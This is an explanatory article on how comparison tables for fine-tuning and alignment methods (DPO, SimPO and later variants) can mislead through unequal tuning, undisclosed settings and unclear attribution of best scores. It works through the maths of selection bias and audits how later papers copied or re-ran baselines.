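# Fair Reporting of Baselines and Variants in Comparison Tables for Fine-Tuning and Alignment Methods

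## What a comparison table claims, and three ways it can mislead

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already been trained on a large body of general text. Alignment methods are fine-tuning methods that aim to bring the model's answers closer to what people want. Researchers have published dozens of them, and the main evidence for a new one is usually a comparison table, with a row for each method and a column for each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers). The baselines are the existing methods in the table, and the starting model if it has a row. Variants are versions of the new method that differ in a component or a setting.

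In this invented example, a paper introduces a method, NewPO, in two variants, A and B. The paper compares them with two baselines: the "SFT model" from which all the training starts, and DPO, an established method from 2023. Scores are percentages, and bold marks the best score in each column.

| | Maths | Instructions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.3 | 60.1 | 22.4 |
| DPO | 54.1 | 63.2 | 31.2 |
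| NewPO-A | **55.5** | 62.8 | **33.0** |
| NewPO-B | 53.9 | **64.5** | 31.9 |

The abstract of this imaginary paper would report that NewPO beats DPO on all three benchmarks, by 1.3 to 1.8 points. Most readers will take that as a causal claim that replacing DPO with NewPO, and changing nothing else, would raise a model's scores by about that much. The numbers support that claim only if the many other things that affect scores were the same for both methods.

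### From a pretrained model to a row in the table

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. It can continue a document, but it answers questions unreliably. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them. Good examples are expensive to write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference training uses these judgements, recorded as pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked.

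The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Its predictions serve as the rewards, minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate. Rewards can also come from other sources, such as a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem.

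Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. In RLHF the human judgements go into a reward model, which then trains the language model; in DPO, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the language model trains on the judgements directly. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss, which for DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

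Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the answer they rejected. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model in training has weights $\theta$ and gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, gives the same answer with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and $\rho(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The developer chooses $\beta$.

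The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began, so the loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. At the start, $\rho$ equals 1 for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair drops to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$ but only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model drift further from its starting point, because it has to move further to reach the same loss. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order also get more weight in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

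The formula follows from the RLHF objective. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the model that best trades reward against drift has the form $\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and takes a great deal of computation. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the loss.

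### Settings, seeds and noise

$\beta$ is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training rather than learned from data. Other hyperparameters include the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step. A paper's tuning budget for a method is the number of settings its authors tried before reporting a score.

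Two runs with identical hyperparameters get different scores because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices. The standard deviation across seeds is the typical distance of one run's score from the average of many. The standard error is the typical error of an average, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the standard deviation is one point, an average over three seeds has a standard error of 0.58 points. The limited number of questions in a benchmark adds further error. On GSM8K, a widely used test of 1,319 school maths problems, this error gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 1.4 points.

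Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and measured a standard deviation on GSM8K of 0.61 points over three seeds, and of 2.27 points over five seeds in another set of runs. Estimates from so few runs are rough, but one point is a reasonable working estimate of seed noise.

Authors put aside a validation set of questions for making choices, such as which learning rate to keep. A test benchmark is meant for the score they report after making those choices.

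### Three faults

Suppose the invented paper tried 48 settings for each NewPO variant, combining three learning rates, four values of $\beta$ and four values of a setting that DPO lacks. For DPO, it tried the same three learning rates and kept $\beta$ at its usual value. This is a tuning asymmetry, a difference between methods in tuning budget, search range or care that is large enough to affect their ranking. The table does not show it. Equal counts would not guarantee fairness either, since the same three learning rates may include the best one for NewPO but miss the best one for DPO.

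DPO's 63.2 on the instructions benchmark may be copied from an earlier paper that trained for one pass over the data, while the NewPO paper trained for three, and perhaps neither paper gives the maximum answer length at test time. These are undisclosed settings, meaning training or test choices that affect a score and that the paper does not report. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether NewPO's 1.3-point lead comes from the method, though the comparison may still be fair. Papers often omit search ranges too. Some, such as the SimPO paper (2024), print them. But *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, and found that many of those that did tune gave only the final best result, so readers could not check whether the search had covered the best setting for each method.

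The remaining fault, which the bold type hides, is unclear best-score attribution, where the paper does not make clear which method or variant gets credit for the highest score. Neither variant supports the claim that "NewPO beats DPO on all three benchmarks". Variant A loses to DPO on instructions by 0.4 points, and variant B loses on maths by 0.2. Averaged over the benchmarks, variant A leads DPO by 0.9 points and variant B leads it by 0.6. Averaging the three bold scores gives a lead of 1.5 points, but those scores do not all come from the same model.

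None of this requires anyone to report what they know to be false. Computing time is limited, and a team that spends months on its own method will run it many times and fix what breaks it, while running the baseline once from a published recipe. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that the inventors of a rival network had tuned it more extensively than others tuned the baseline, and called this "nearly unavoidable during model development". Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, examined a table of their own that showed a win, and found one of its defects only while checking their files for the paper.

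### Why a larger search raises the score

Tuning asymmetry would distort a table even if tuning never improved a method. Suppose authors try $K$ settings of a method, all with the same true score $\mu$. Each measured score is $\mu$ plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$, and the authors report the highest score.

The highest of $K$ standard normal draws lies below $x$ only if all of them do, which has probability $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, $K\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\varphi(x)$, with $\varphi$ the normal density. Its mean is

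$$\kappa_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx,$$

and the reported score averages $\mu + s\,\kappa_K$. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates twice this integral, the expected distance between the highest draw and the lowest. Half of his values gives a $\kappa_K$ of 0.85 for 3 tries and 1.63 for 12. For 48 tries it is 2.23, by a curve that Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, fitted to exact values. (The popular shortcut $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is only an upper bound, and a poor one for small searches: it gives 1.48 for 3 tries.)

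Suppose the noise is one point and NewPO-A and DPO have the same true maths score, 53.25. The expected reported score is then 54.1 for DPO with three tries and 55.5 for NewPO-A with 48. These are the scores in the invented table, although the two methods are equally good. If DPO had received 12 tries, its expected reported score would have been 54.9, and the gap would have been 0.6 instead of 1.4.

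The ranking is even more lopsided. Each of 51 draws from the same distribution is equally likely to be the highest, so the winner is one of NewPO's 48 with probability 48/51, or 94%.

Real searches depart from these assumptions in two ways. First, some of the noise is common to all settings. An easy batch of test questions, for example, raises every score and doesn't affect which setting comes out on top. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) includes this shared noise in a model of systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whatever scores best. In that model, only the noise specific to each candidate affects which one is chosen and inflates the best score. If half the variance of the one-point noise is shared, the rest has a standard deviation of 0.71 points, and choosing the best of 48 tries inflates the score by 1.6 points instead of 2.2.

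Settings also differ in truth. Let their true scores spread with standard deviation $d$, and let $e$ be the noise peculiar to each. The formula that Hu and Tang derive for the average overstatement of the winner then simplifies to

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{d^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K.$$

When $d$ and $e$ are both one point, the best of 48 settings scores 3.2 points above the average setting, and half of that lead is illusory. If $d$ is two points and $e$ is still one, the best setting scores 5 points above average, and 1 of those points is illusory.

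An unequal search is still unfair when the differences between settings are real. When $d$ and $e$ are both one point, 48 tries give NewPO a setting that is truly 1.6 points better than its average one, while 3 tries give DPO one that is 0.6 points better. NewPO's measured lead is nearly two points. About half of that lead is luck, which a fresh test with fresh seeds would expose. The other half would remain in any number of fresh tests, but it comes from the unequal search rather than the method, and only a longer search for DPO would remove it.

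Melis and colleagues offer a check on how much of a winner's lead is luck. Their automatic tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of their networks. When they retrained the best settings with new seeds, the tuner's best validation results were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. If the trials had been independent and the settings equally good, the gap would have been more than three standard deviations. Real differences between settings were therefore evidently much larger than the noise in that search.

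### Choosing on the test benchmark

The bias grows if the authors compare settings on the same questions that supply the reported score. A run may score well by luck because its seed produced better weights or because its answers happen to suit the questions. Suppose that each kind of luck accounts for half the variance of the one-point noise. Choosing among 48 equally good settings on the test benchmark then inflates the reported score by 2.2 points. If the authors instead choose on a validation set of the same size and score the winner once on the test benchmark, the luck with the questions does not carry over, and the bias falls to 1.1 points. Retraining the chosen setting with a new seed removes the remaining bias.

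In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say the underlying confusion is between the best candidate's score on the questions used in the search and how well the whole routine of tuning and deploying would do on new questions. The two match only when nobody has searched. Hu and Tang measured the gap in their self-rewriting systems. Final scores on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Those systems reuse the same few questions over many rounds, so an ordinary hyperparameter search should inflate scores less, but choosing a candidate on a small benchmark is still clearly risky.

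In Zhang and Zhao's audit of their own program, Orcetra, unequal computing time distorted the comparison more than choosing on the test data did. Orcetra automatically picks and tunes models for tabular data. It had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best, and it had taken a median of 120 seconds where the limit was 60. On the datasets they reran with both problems fixed, its win rate against two established rivals fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They scored the same searches with and without choosing on the test data, on 104 datasets, and put the effect of that choice at 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time, though by elimination rather than a separate experiment. Choosing on the test data inflated accuracy by an average of 0.27 points, compared with 1.30 from a formula that treats all the test error as specific to each candidate.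 Part of that gap exists because the two figures measure different things, but much of it exists because the candidates were scored on the same test rows.

### History: LSTMs and GANs

Re-tuned baselines overturned published claims years before DPO existed. In 2017 Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM, a text-processing network from 1997, with the same automatic search they used for two newer designs with better published scores. On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, their LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better), against 59.7 and 62.2 for the newer designs. An earlier paper had reported 69.0 for an LSTM with 28 million parameters. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. Later that year, in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tried 100 random settings for each of seven kinds of GAN,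 image generators that learn through a contest between two networks. They found no kind that consistently beat the original "non-saturating" GAN, and observed that a "bad" model with a large search budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. In their results, however, the Wasserstein GAN had a better average than the original on all four datasets, though on one of them the margin was well within the noise. They also used the test images to pick the best model from each search, but they did this for every method and then retrained each winner 50 times with new seeds.

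## The SimPO comparison table of 2024 and the papers that build on it

Several later papers on preference training take their baseline scores or training recipe from one table in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). The paper uses the table to support Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a method that resembles DPO but needs no reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen tried to treat the baselines fairly and gave enough detail for readers to check how far they succeeded.

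### The loss and the claim

SimPO keeps DPO's preference pairs and its logistic function, and changes what goes inside:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), so each answer's score is its average log probability per token, times $\beta$. Averaging matters because an answer's total log probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers get low totals whatever their quality. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The totals are −200 and −120, so the model seems to favour the rejected answer, even though the preferred answer's average is 0.2 higher.

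SimPO also adds a target margin $\gamma$. With $\beta = 2$, the lead of 0.2 becomes 0.4 inside the logistic function, and the loss on this pair would be 0.51 without a margin. Setting $\gamma = 1$ raises the loss to 1.04, and training pushes the two answers further apart.

Dividing by length also changes which values of $\beta$ are useful. For an answer of 200 tokens, SimPO with $\beta = 2$ multiplies the summed log probability by 0.01, which is an ordinary value of $\beta$ in DPO. The two methods' values of $\beta$ therefore look very different even when they have a similar effect.

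Meng and colleagues argue that DPO's training objective does not match how the trained model generates answers. DPO rewards an answer for gaining probability relative to a reference model, but the trained model generates its answers without one. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains that average directly. It also cut running time by roughly 20% and memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. The main claim is that SimPO improves quality, with a lead over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, both chat benchmarks.

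Their follow-up experiments give mixed evidence about where that lead comes from. Dividing DPO's log ratios by answer length, while keeping the reference model, raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 21.0 on one Mistral model, close to SimPO's 21.5, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 on another. They do not say whether they searched for a new $\beta$, which would have been necessary because dividing by length changes the scale of the log ratios.

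### The table

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B from two starting points each, Base and Instruct, for a total of four set-ups. In the Base set-ups, they did SFT themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs. In the Instruct set-ups, they started with the developers' released chat models. Each of these models generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and the researchers used a separate scoring model to pick the best and worst to form a pair.

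The table includes seven baselines besides DPO. RRHF and SLiC-HF penalise the model for ranking a pair wrongly, and both add an SFT term. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. CPO and ORPO drop the reference model and add an SFT term. R-DPO is DPO with a correction for answer length.

On AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500), a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval 2 yields a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers. For MT-Bench (80 questions), the table includes ratings from 1 to 10 by two judges, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. That makes five columns for each set-up and twenty in all. The sample below gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the Arena-Hard win rate. Bold marks the highest score among all the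 methods, including those left out here.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| CPO | 9.8 / 6.9 | 23.8 / **22.6** | 10.8 / 5.8 | 28.9 / 28.8 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 / 8.0 | 27.3 / 16.1 | 17.6 / 17.2 | 41.1 / 33.1 |
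| SimPO | **21.5** / **16.6** | **32.1** / 21.0 | **22.0** / **23.4** | **44.7** / **33.8** |

SimPO has the sole highest score in 13 of the 20 columns and ties for the highest in two. It loses to CPO on Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct, and in all four set-ups some baseline beats it by 0.1 to 0.3 points on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge. Meng and colleagues point out the CPO result themselves. CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length. They attribute small differences on MT-Bench to chance.

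Some of SimPO's wins are as uncertain as its losses. On Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Instruct, its 95% interval of 32.0 to 35.9 overlaps with DPO's interval of 30.3 to 34.8. The length-controlled column is much stronger evidence for SimPO. It leads the best baseline there by 3.6 to 4.8 points in every set-up, and the standard deviations printed for these methods' win rates are between 1.0 and 1.4.

### Counting the settings

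Meng and colleagues warned that the importance of careful tuning "may have been underestimated in prior research", which would have left earlier baselines too weak. They acted on the warning. One of KTO's authors advised them on training it, and CPO's lead author helped to verify the CPO runs. They started ORPO from the SFT model because that gave it better scores than its usual starting point. They fixed the batch size at 128 and training at one pass over the data for every method, after preliminary trials. Then they searched the same four learning rates for each method, between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, along with its own settings. They printed the ranges, so the combinations can be counted:

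| Method | Values of the method's own settings | Combinations with four learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, KTO, CPO | 3 of β | 12 each |
| RRHF, IPO, ORPO | 4 of one setting | 16 each |
| R-DPO | 3 of β, 4 of the length correction | 48 |
| SimPO | 2 of β, 6 of γ | 48 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 each of two settings | 64 |

The last column assumes a full grid. The paper gives the ranges and does not state that its authors ran every combination.

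By these counts, SimPO tried four times as many combinations as DPO, 48 against 12. By the expected-maximum calculation in the opening section, the extra tries would favour SimPO by only about 0.6 points if the noise is one point, but its measured leads over DPO run from 3.8 to 6.4 points. R-DPO also had 48 combinations and still finished 3.6 to 4.8 points behind SimPO. Luck from a longer search is therefore a poor explanation of SimPO's lead.

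A worse problem is that the range searched for DPO may have been too high. The three values of $\beta$ were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, later trained DPO from a Llama-3-8B base model on the same kind of data and got length-controlled win rates of 19.2, 10.4 and 8.7 at those three values. If the 2024 runs behaved in the same way, two of DPO's three values were wasted in that set-up, and the best one was the smallest tried. An even smaller $\beta$ might have done better, but neither paper reports one for DPO in that set-up.

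Some of SimPO's chosen settings were also at the ends of its search ranges. Each of the four learning rates on the list was chosen once, including the lowest and the highest. The chosen margin was the largest on the list for Mistral-Base (1.6) and the smallest for Mistral-Instruct (0.3). In July 2024 Meng and colleagues added a new version of the Llama-3-Instruct set-up, with a stronger scoring model to label the pairs, and used $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$ for SimPO. Both values are far outside the published ranges. The official code seems to have used the same combination since then, judging by the settings that a later paper, GAW-PO, took from it. SimPO may therefore have been under-tuned in the original table too.

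In the July version, SimPO scored 53.7 on the length-controlled measure and DPO scored 48.2, but both had a raw win rate of 47.5. It is unclear from the account of that version whether the baselines' ranges also grew.

A further experiment shows how much these choices affected the comparison. With the July data, SimPO scored 38.8 at a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$, 44.6 at $5\times10^{-7}$ and 53.7 at $10^{-6}$. At either of the lower rates, it would have scored below DPO, which reached 48.2. The chat columns do not show that accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, fell to 57.4% at the highest rate, compared with 77.0% at the middle rate and 78.5% before preference training.

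### Gaps in the record

Meng and colleagues report the best performance of each baseline but do not say which data they used to select it. If they used AlpacaEval 2, every score in that column is somewhat inflated, and more so for methods with larger grids. They print the chosen $\beta$, $\gamma$ and learning rate for SimPO in each set-up but no chosen settings for the baselines, so anyone reproducing DPO's 18.2 on Llama-3-Base has twelve candidate settings to try. Meng and colleagues also do not report the number of training seeds. The printed standard deviations are about as large as 805 prompts alone would produce, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs.

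One test setting, however, favoured DPO if it favoured any method. Models write AlpacaEval 2 answers by random sampling, and the temperature controls how random the sampling is. For Llama-3-Base, Meng and colleagues chose the temperature by trying five values with DPO, then used it for every method.

A September 2024 comparison on the model Gemma-2-9B is less even, with one row for DPO and three for SimPO at different learning rates. All three SimPO models beat DPO's length-controlled score of 67.8 by at least 3.2 points. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 58.9, higher than two of the SimPO models, which scored 58.3, and lower than the third, which scored 59.1. If the table had included only one SimPO row, chosen in advance, DPO could easily have come first in that column. The best SimPO model later raised Gemma from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.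 That result does not depend on an automated judge, but it compares SimPO with the original Gemma, not with DPO.

### Papers that copied the scores

Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, proposed a method that keeps the model close to the reference model on pairs the reference already ranks well and lets it move further on the others. He trained DPO and SimPO himself. Where his AlpacaEval 2 scores were lower than the published ones, he reported the published ones and marked them with a star. Each baseline therefore gets the better of two results, which protects it against a careless re-run.

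In the two set-ups that the papers share, every DPO and SimPO score on AlpacaEval 2 has a star. MIPO clearly beats the starred DPO scores and roughly ties with the starred SimPO scores. On Mistral-Base, its length-controlled rate is higher than SimPO's (22.0 against 21.4), but its raw rate is lower (17.5 against 20.8). On Llama-3-Instruct, its length-controlled rate is lower and its raw rate very slightly higher. Jang does not list the lower scores that he replaced, but his introduction mentions a 54.24% improvement over DPO on Mistral-Base. That implies a DPO score of 14.3, presumably from his own run, rather than the 15.1 in his table.

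The rule can help only where a published score exists. Jang reports his largest lead over DPO, 34.1 to 25.1, for Llama-3-Instruct trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, a combination missing from the 2024 table. In the shared Llama-3-Instruct set-up, his lead is 3.3 points. DPO's 25.1 is below the 26.0 that Meng and colleagues measured for the same model before any preference training. DPO may work badly on those pairs, but a baseline that scores below its starting model should be checked before anyone measures a lead against it.

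In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (April 2026), Liao, Zheng and colleagues copied far more scores and did not mark them as copied. Their method, RMiPO, uses SimPO's loss but sets the margin for each pair according to how much more strongly the prompt is tied to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. They say they tuned every baseline extensively within its recommended range. Yet all 84 scores in the rows for the starting model, DPO, SLiC-HF, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO match the 2024 scores to the last printed digit.

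Fresh runs would not produce that, since scores change even without retraining. When Jang generated new MT-Bench answers from the released DPO and SimPO models, the ratings were 0.2 to 0.3 points below the published ones. The printed search ranges are also inconsistent with fresh runs. Liao and colleagues list 2, 4, 6 and 8 as the values of $\beta$ they searched for SimPO, but the SimPO scores in their Instruct columns match runs that used 2.5.

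The copied scores include what looks like a labelling error. For Llama-3-Base, the SimPO paper's main table and appendix assign the same three pairs of AlpacaEval 2 scores to different methods. For example, a length-controlled win rate of 12.3 and a raw win rate of 13.7 belong to SLiC-HF in the main table and to CPO in the appendix. The appendix is more plausible, because CPO wrote by far the longest answers, and long answers typically have a higher raw win rate than length-controlled one. SimPO's rank is the same either way. Liao and colleagues repeat the main table's version, so their 2026 comparison probably still lists CPO's scores under SLiC-HF.

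It is only partly clear how RMiPO was tuned. The paper presents the method as free of manual tuning, but it still needs a $\beta$, set to 2, and upper and lower limits for the margin. The limits are 0.3 and 1.6, the ends of the range that Meng and colleagues searched for SimPO, so RMiPO benefits from an earlier search on the same models and benchmarks. RMiPO's length-controlled scores are 0.8 to 6.0 points higher than the copied SimPO scores. No DPO or SimPO model was trained and judged in the same way as RMiPO, so readers cannot tell how much of that lead comes from the new margin.

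### Papers that ran the baselines again

The two papers from October 2026 trained their own baselines. Qu and colleagues propose LSC-DPO, which adjusts DPO's $\beta$ during training so that the loss stays responsive to further changes in the model. They followed the SimPO training recipe, starting from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and gave every method the same learning rate, $5\times10^{-7}$. Their Llama experiment repeats the Llama-3-Base set-up of 2024, so the length-controlled win rates can be placed side by side:

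| | Meng and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| R-DPO | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| LSC-DPO | – | 22.7 |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.5, and on Qwen3-8B SimPO falls slightly behind, at 16.8 against 17.2. This weakens the 2024 claim but does not refute it. Meng and colleagues had found that the best learning rate differs between methods, so a shared rate favors some of them. IPO and ORPO lost nearly six points each, which suggests that the re-run's settings suited them poorly. Qu and colleagues do not list the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ they used for SimPO, so a reader cannot tell whether its smaller lead reflects a fairer comparison or worse settings. Under Jang's rule, SimPO's entry would have been 22.0, and LSC-DPO would have led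 it by 0.7 points instead of 3.0.

LSC-DPO had a more generous search. Qu and colleagues tried eight values of its target setting on AlpacaEval 2, and their main table reports the score from the best value for each model, 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen. They explain that a separate development set had already narrowed the choice to between 0.35 and 0.45, and they call the eight-value comparison a sensitivity analysis. That range still includes three of the tested values. Across those three, LSC-DPO averages 21.6 on Llama and 19.9 on Qwen, compared with 22.7 and 22.1 in the main table. Using the averages reduces its lead over the best re-run baseline from 3.0 to 1.9 points on Llama and from 2.7 to 0.5 on Qwen. With standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points on each score, the smaller Qwen lead would be weak evidence of an improvement.

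Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, observe that DPO penalises every token of a rejected answer, including the correct ones. Their method reduces the penalty on tokens whose suppression would also make the preferred answer less likely. They trained it and seven baselines from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model and tested them on eleven benchmarks of maths, reasoning, code and question answering, with three runs each. They took most of the baselines' settings from the original papers or code, and listed all the settings and any deviations. For example, when SimPO failed to learn at its official learning rate of $10^{-6}$, they doubled the rate.

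GAW-PO averaged 41.99 across the benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.02. GAW-PO was trained with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, five times the $2\times10^{-6}$ used for DPO and most of the other baselines. The paper gives the two learning rates several pages apart. The main table therefore combines the effects of the new token weights and the higher learning rate.

In a second, much better designed experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained both DPO and GAW-PO at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, with seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.002. The two methods behaved similarly at the larger values. Since the main table used $\beta = 0.1$, the higher learning rate may account for much of its 0.97-point gap. At the smaller values DPO collapsed, while GAW-PO kept improving and reached 47.82 at 0.002, above the best DPO result in the sweep. GAW-PO therefore does appear to tolerate much more aggressive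 training than DPO, which is a different advantage from the one in the main table.

They also tested whether the weights needed to differ between tokens. Giving every rejected token the same reduced weight, equal to the average of the token-by-token weights, scored 45.73 at $\beta = 0.002$. Uniform down-weighting therefore prevents most of the collapse, and the token-by-token weights add another two points, more than half of them from a single coding benchmark.

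### Copying against re-running

The obvious argument for copying published scores is that it saves compute. A full grid over the nine methods in the 2024 table would take 244 training runs for each set-up, or 976 in total. Qu and colleagues report just under two hours on four high-end GPUs for one run of their method on similar data. At that rate, the grid would need nearly 8,000 GPU-hours. Published scores can also be better than those a rival team would get from a quick re-run, as Jang found.

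But a copied score is comparable only if the test stays the same, and tests that rely on a commercial judge model do not. OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged the 2024 Arena-Hard results. Qu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4.1, to judge the Llama-3-Base models that the SimPO team had released. The starting model, which had come last in 2024 with 3.3, now scored 26.4, higher than every model with preference training. SimPO scored 20.1 and DPO 16.3. According to the 2024 paper, the same retired model judged AlpacaEval 2, and Qu and colleagues do not say which judge they used for that test. Their comparisons between methods still hold because they evaluated all the methods the same way, but the side-by-side scores above need some caution.

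Scores on benchmarks with fixed answers also vary between papers. On GSM8K, the DPO and SimPO models from the 2024 Llama-3-Base set-up scored 38.7% and 31.5%, while the versions that Qu and colleagues trained scored 55.0% and 52.5%. When Qu and colleagues evaluated the released SimPO models themselves, the results were very similar to those for their own versions, so most of the difference probably comes from how the two teams ran the test.

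Copying published ratings can also put the new method at a disadvantage. MIPO's MT-Bench ratings were 7.12 on Mistral-Base and 7.92 on Llama-3-Instruct, below the 7.3 and 8.0 published for both DPO and SimPO. When Jang rated the released models again under his own conditions, MIPO scored higher than both.

Re-running is therefore the better default, provided the published score is shown next to the new one. Readers can then tell from a shortfall like that of IPO or ORPO that the re-run may have been careless. A team that cannot run a full search could at least train each baseline once with the best settings from the original search. This is possible for SimPO because Meng and colleagues printed those settings, but they did not print them for DPO or the other seven baselines.

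## Preference-training methods compared again after each was tuned

Neither Meng and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues ran a wide hyperparameter search for every method when they compared SimPO with DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) came much closer in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They used about 650 GPU-days to tune eight methods, none of which was their own. The paper first appeared in February 2025, and a much-revised version followed at ICML 2026.

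Four of the eight methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) have pointwise losses, in which one term pushes the preferred answer's score up and another pushes the rejected answer's score down, regardless of the gap between them. Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term, but Gorbatovski and colleagues class it as pointwise.

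### A separate SFT stage for ORPO and ASFT

Most of these methods start from an SFT model and have a $\beta$. ORPO and ASFT have neither, because their inventors designed them to do SFT and preference training in one stage. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, averaged per token, and let $o=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log odds. The two losses are

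$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l),$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\left[\log\sigma(o_w)+\log\sigma(-o_l)\right].$$

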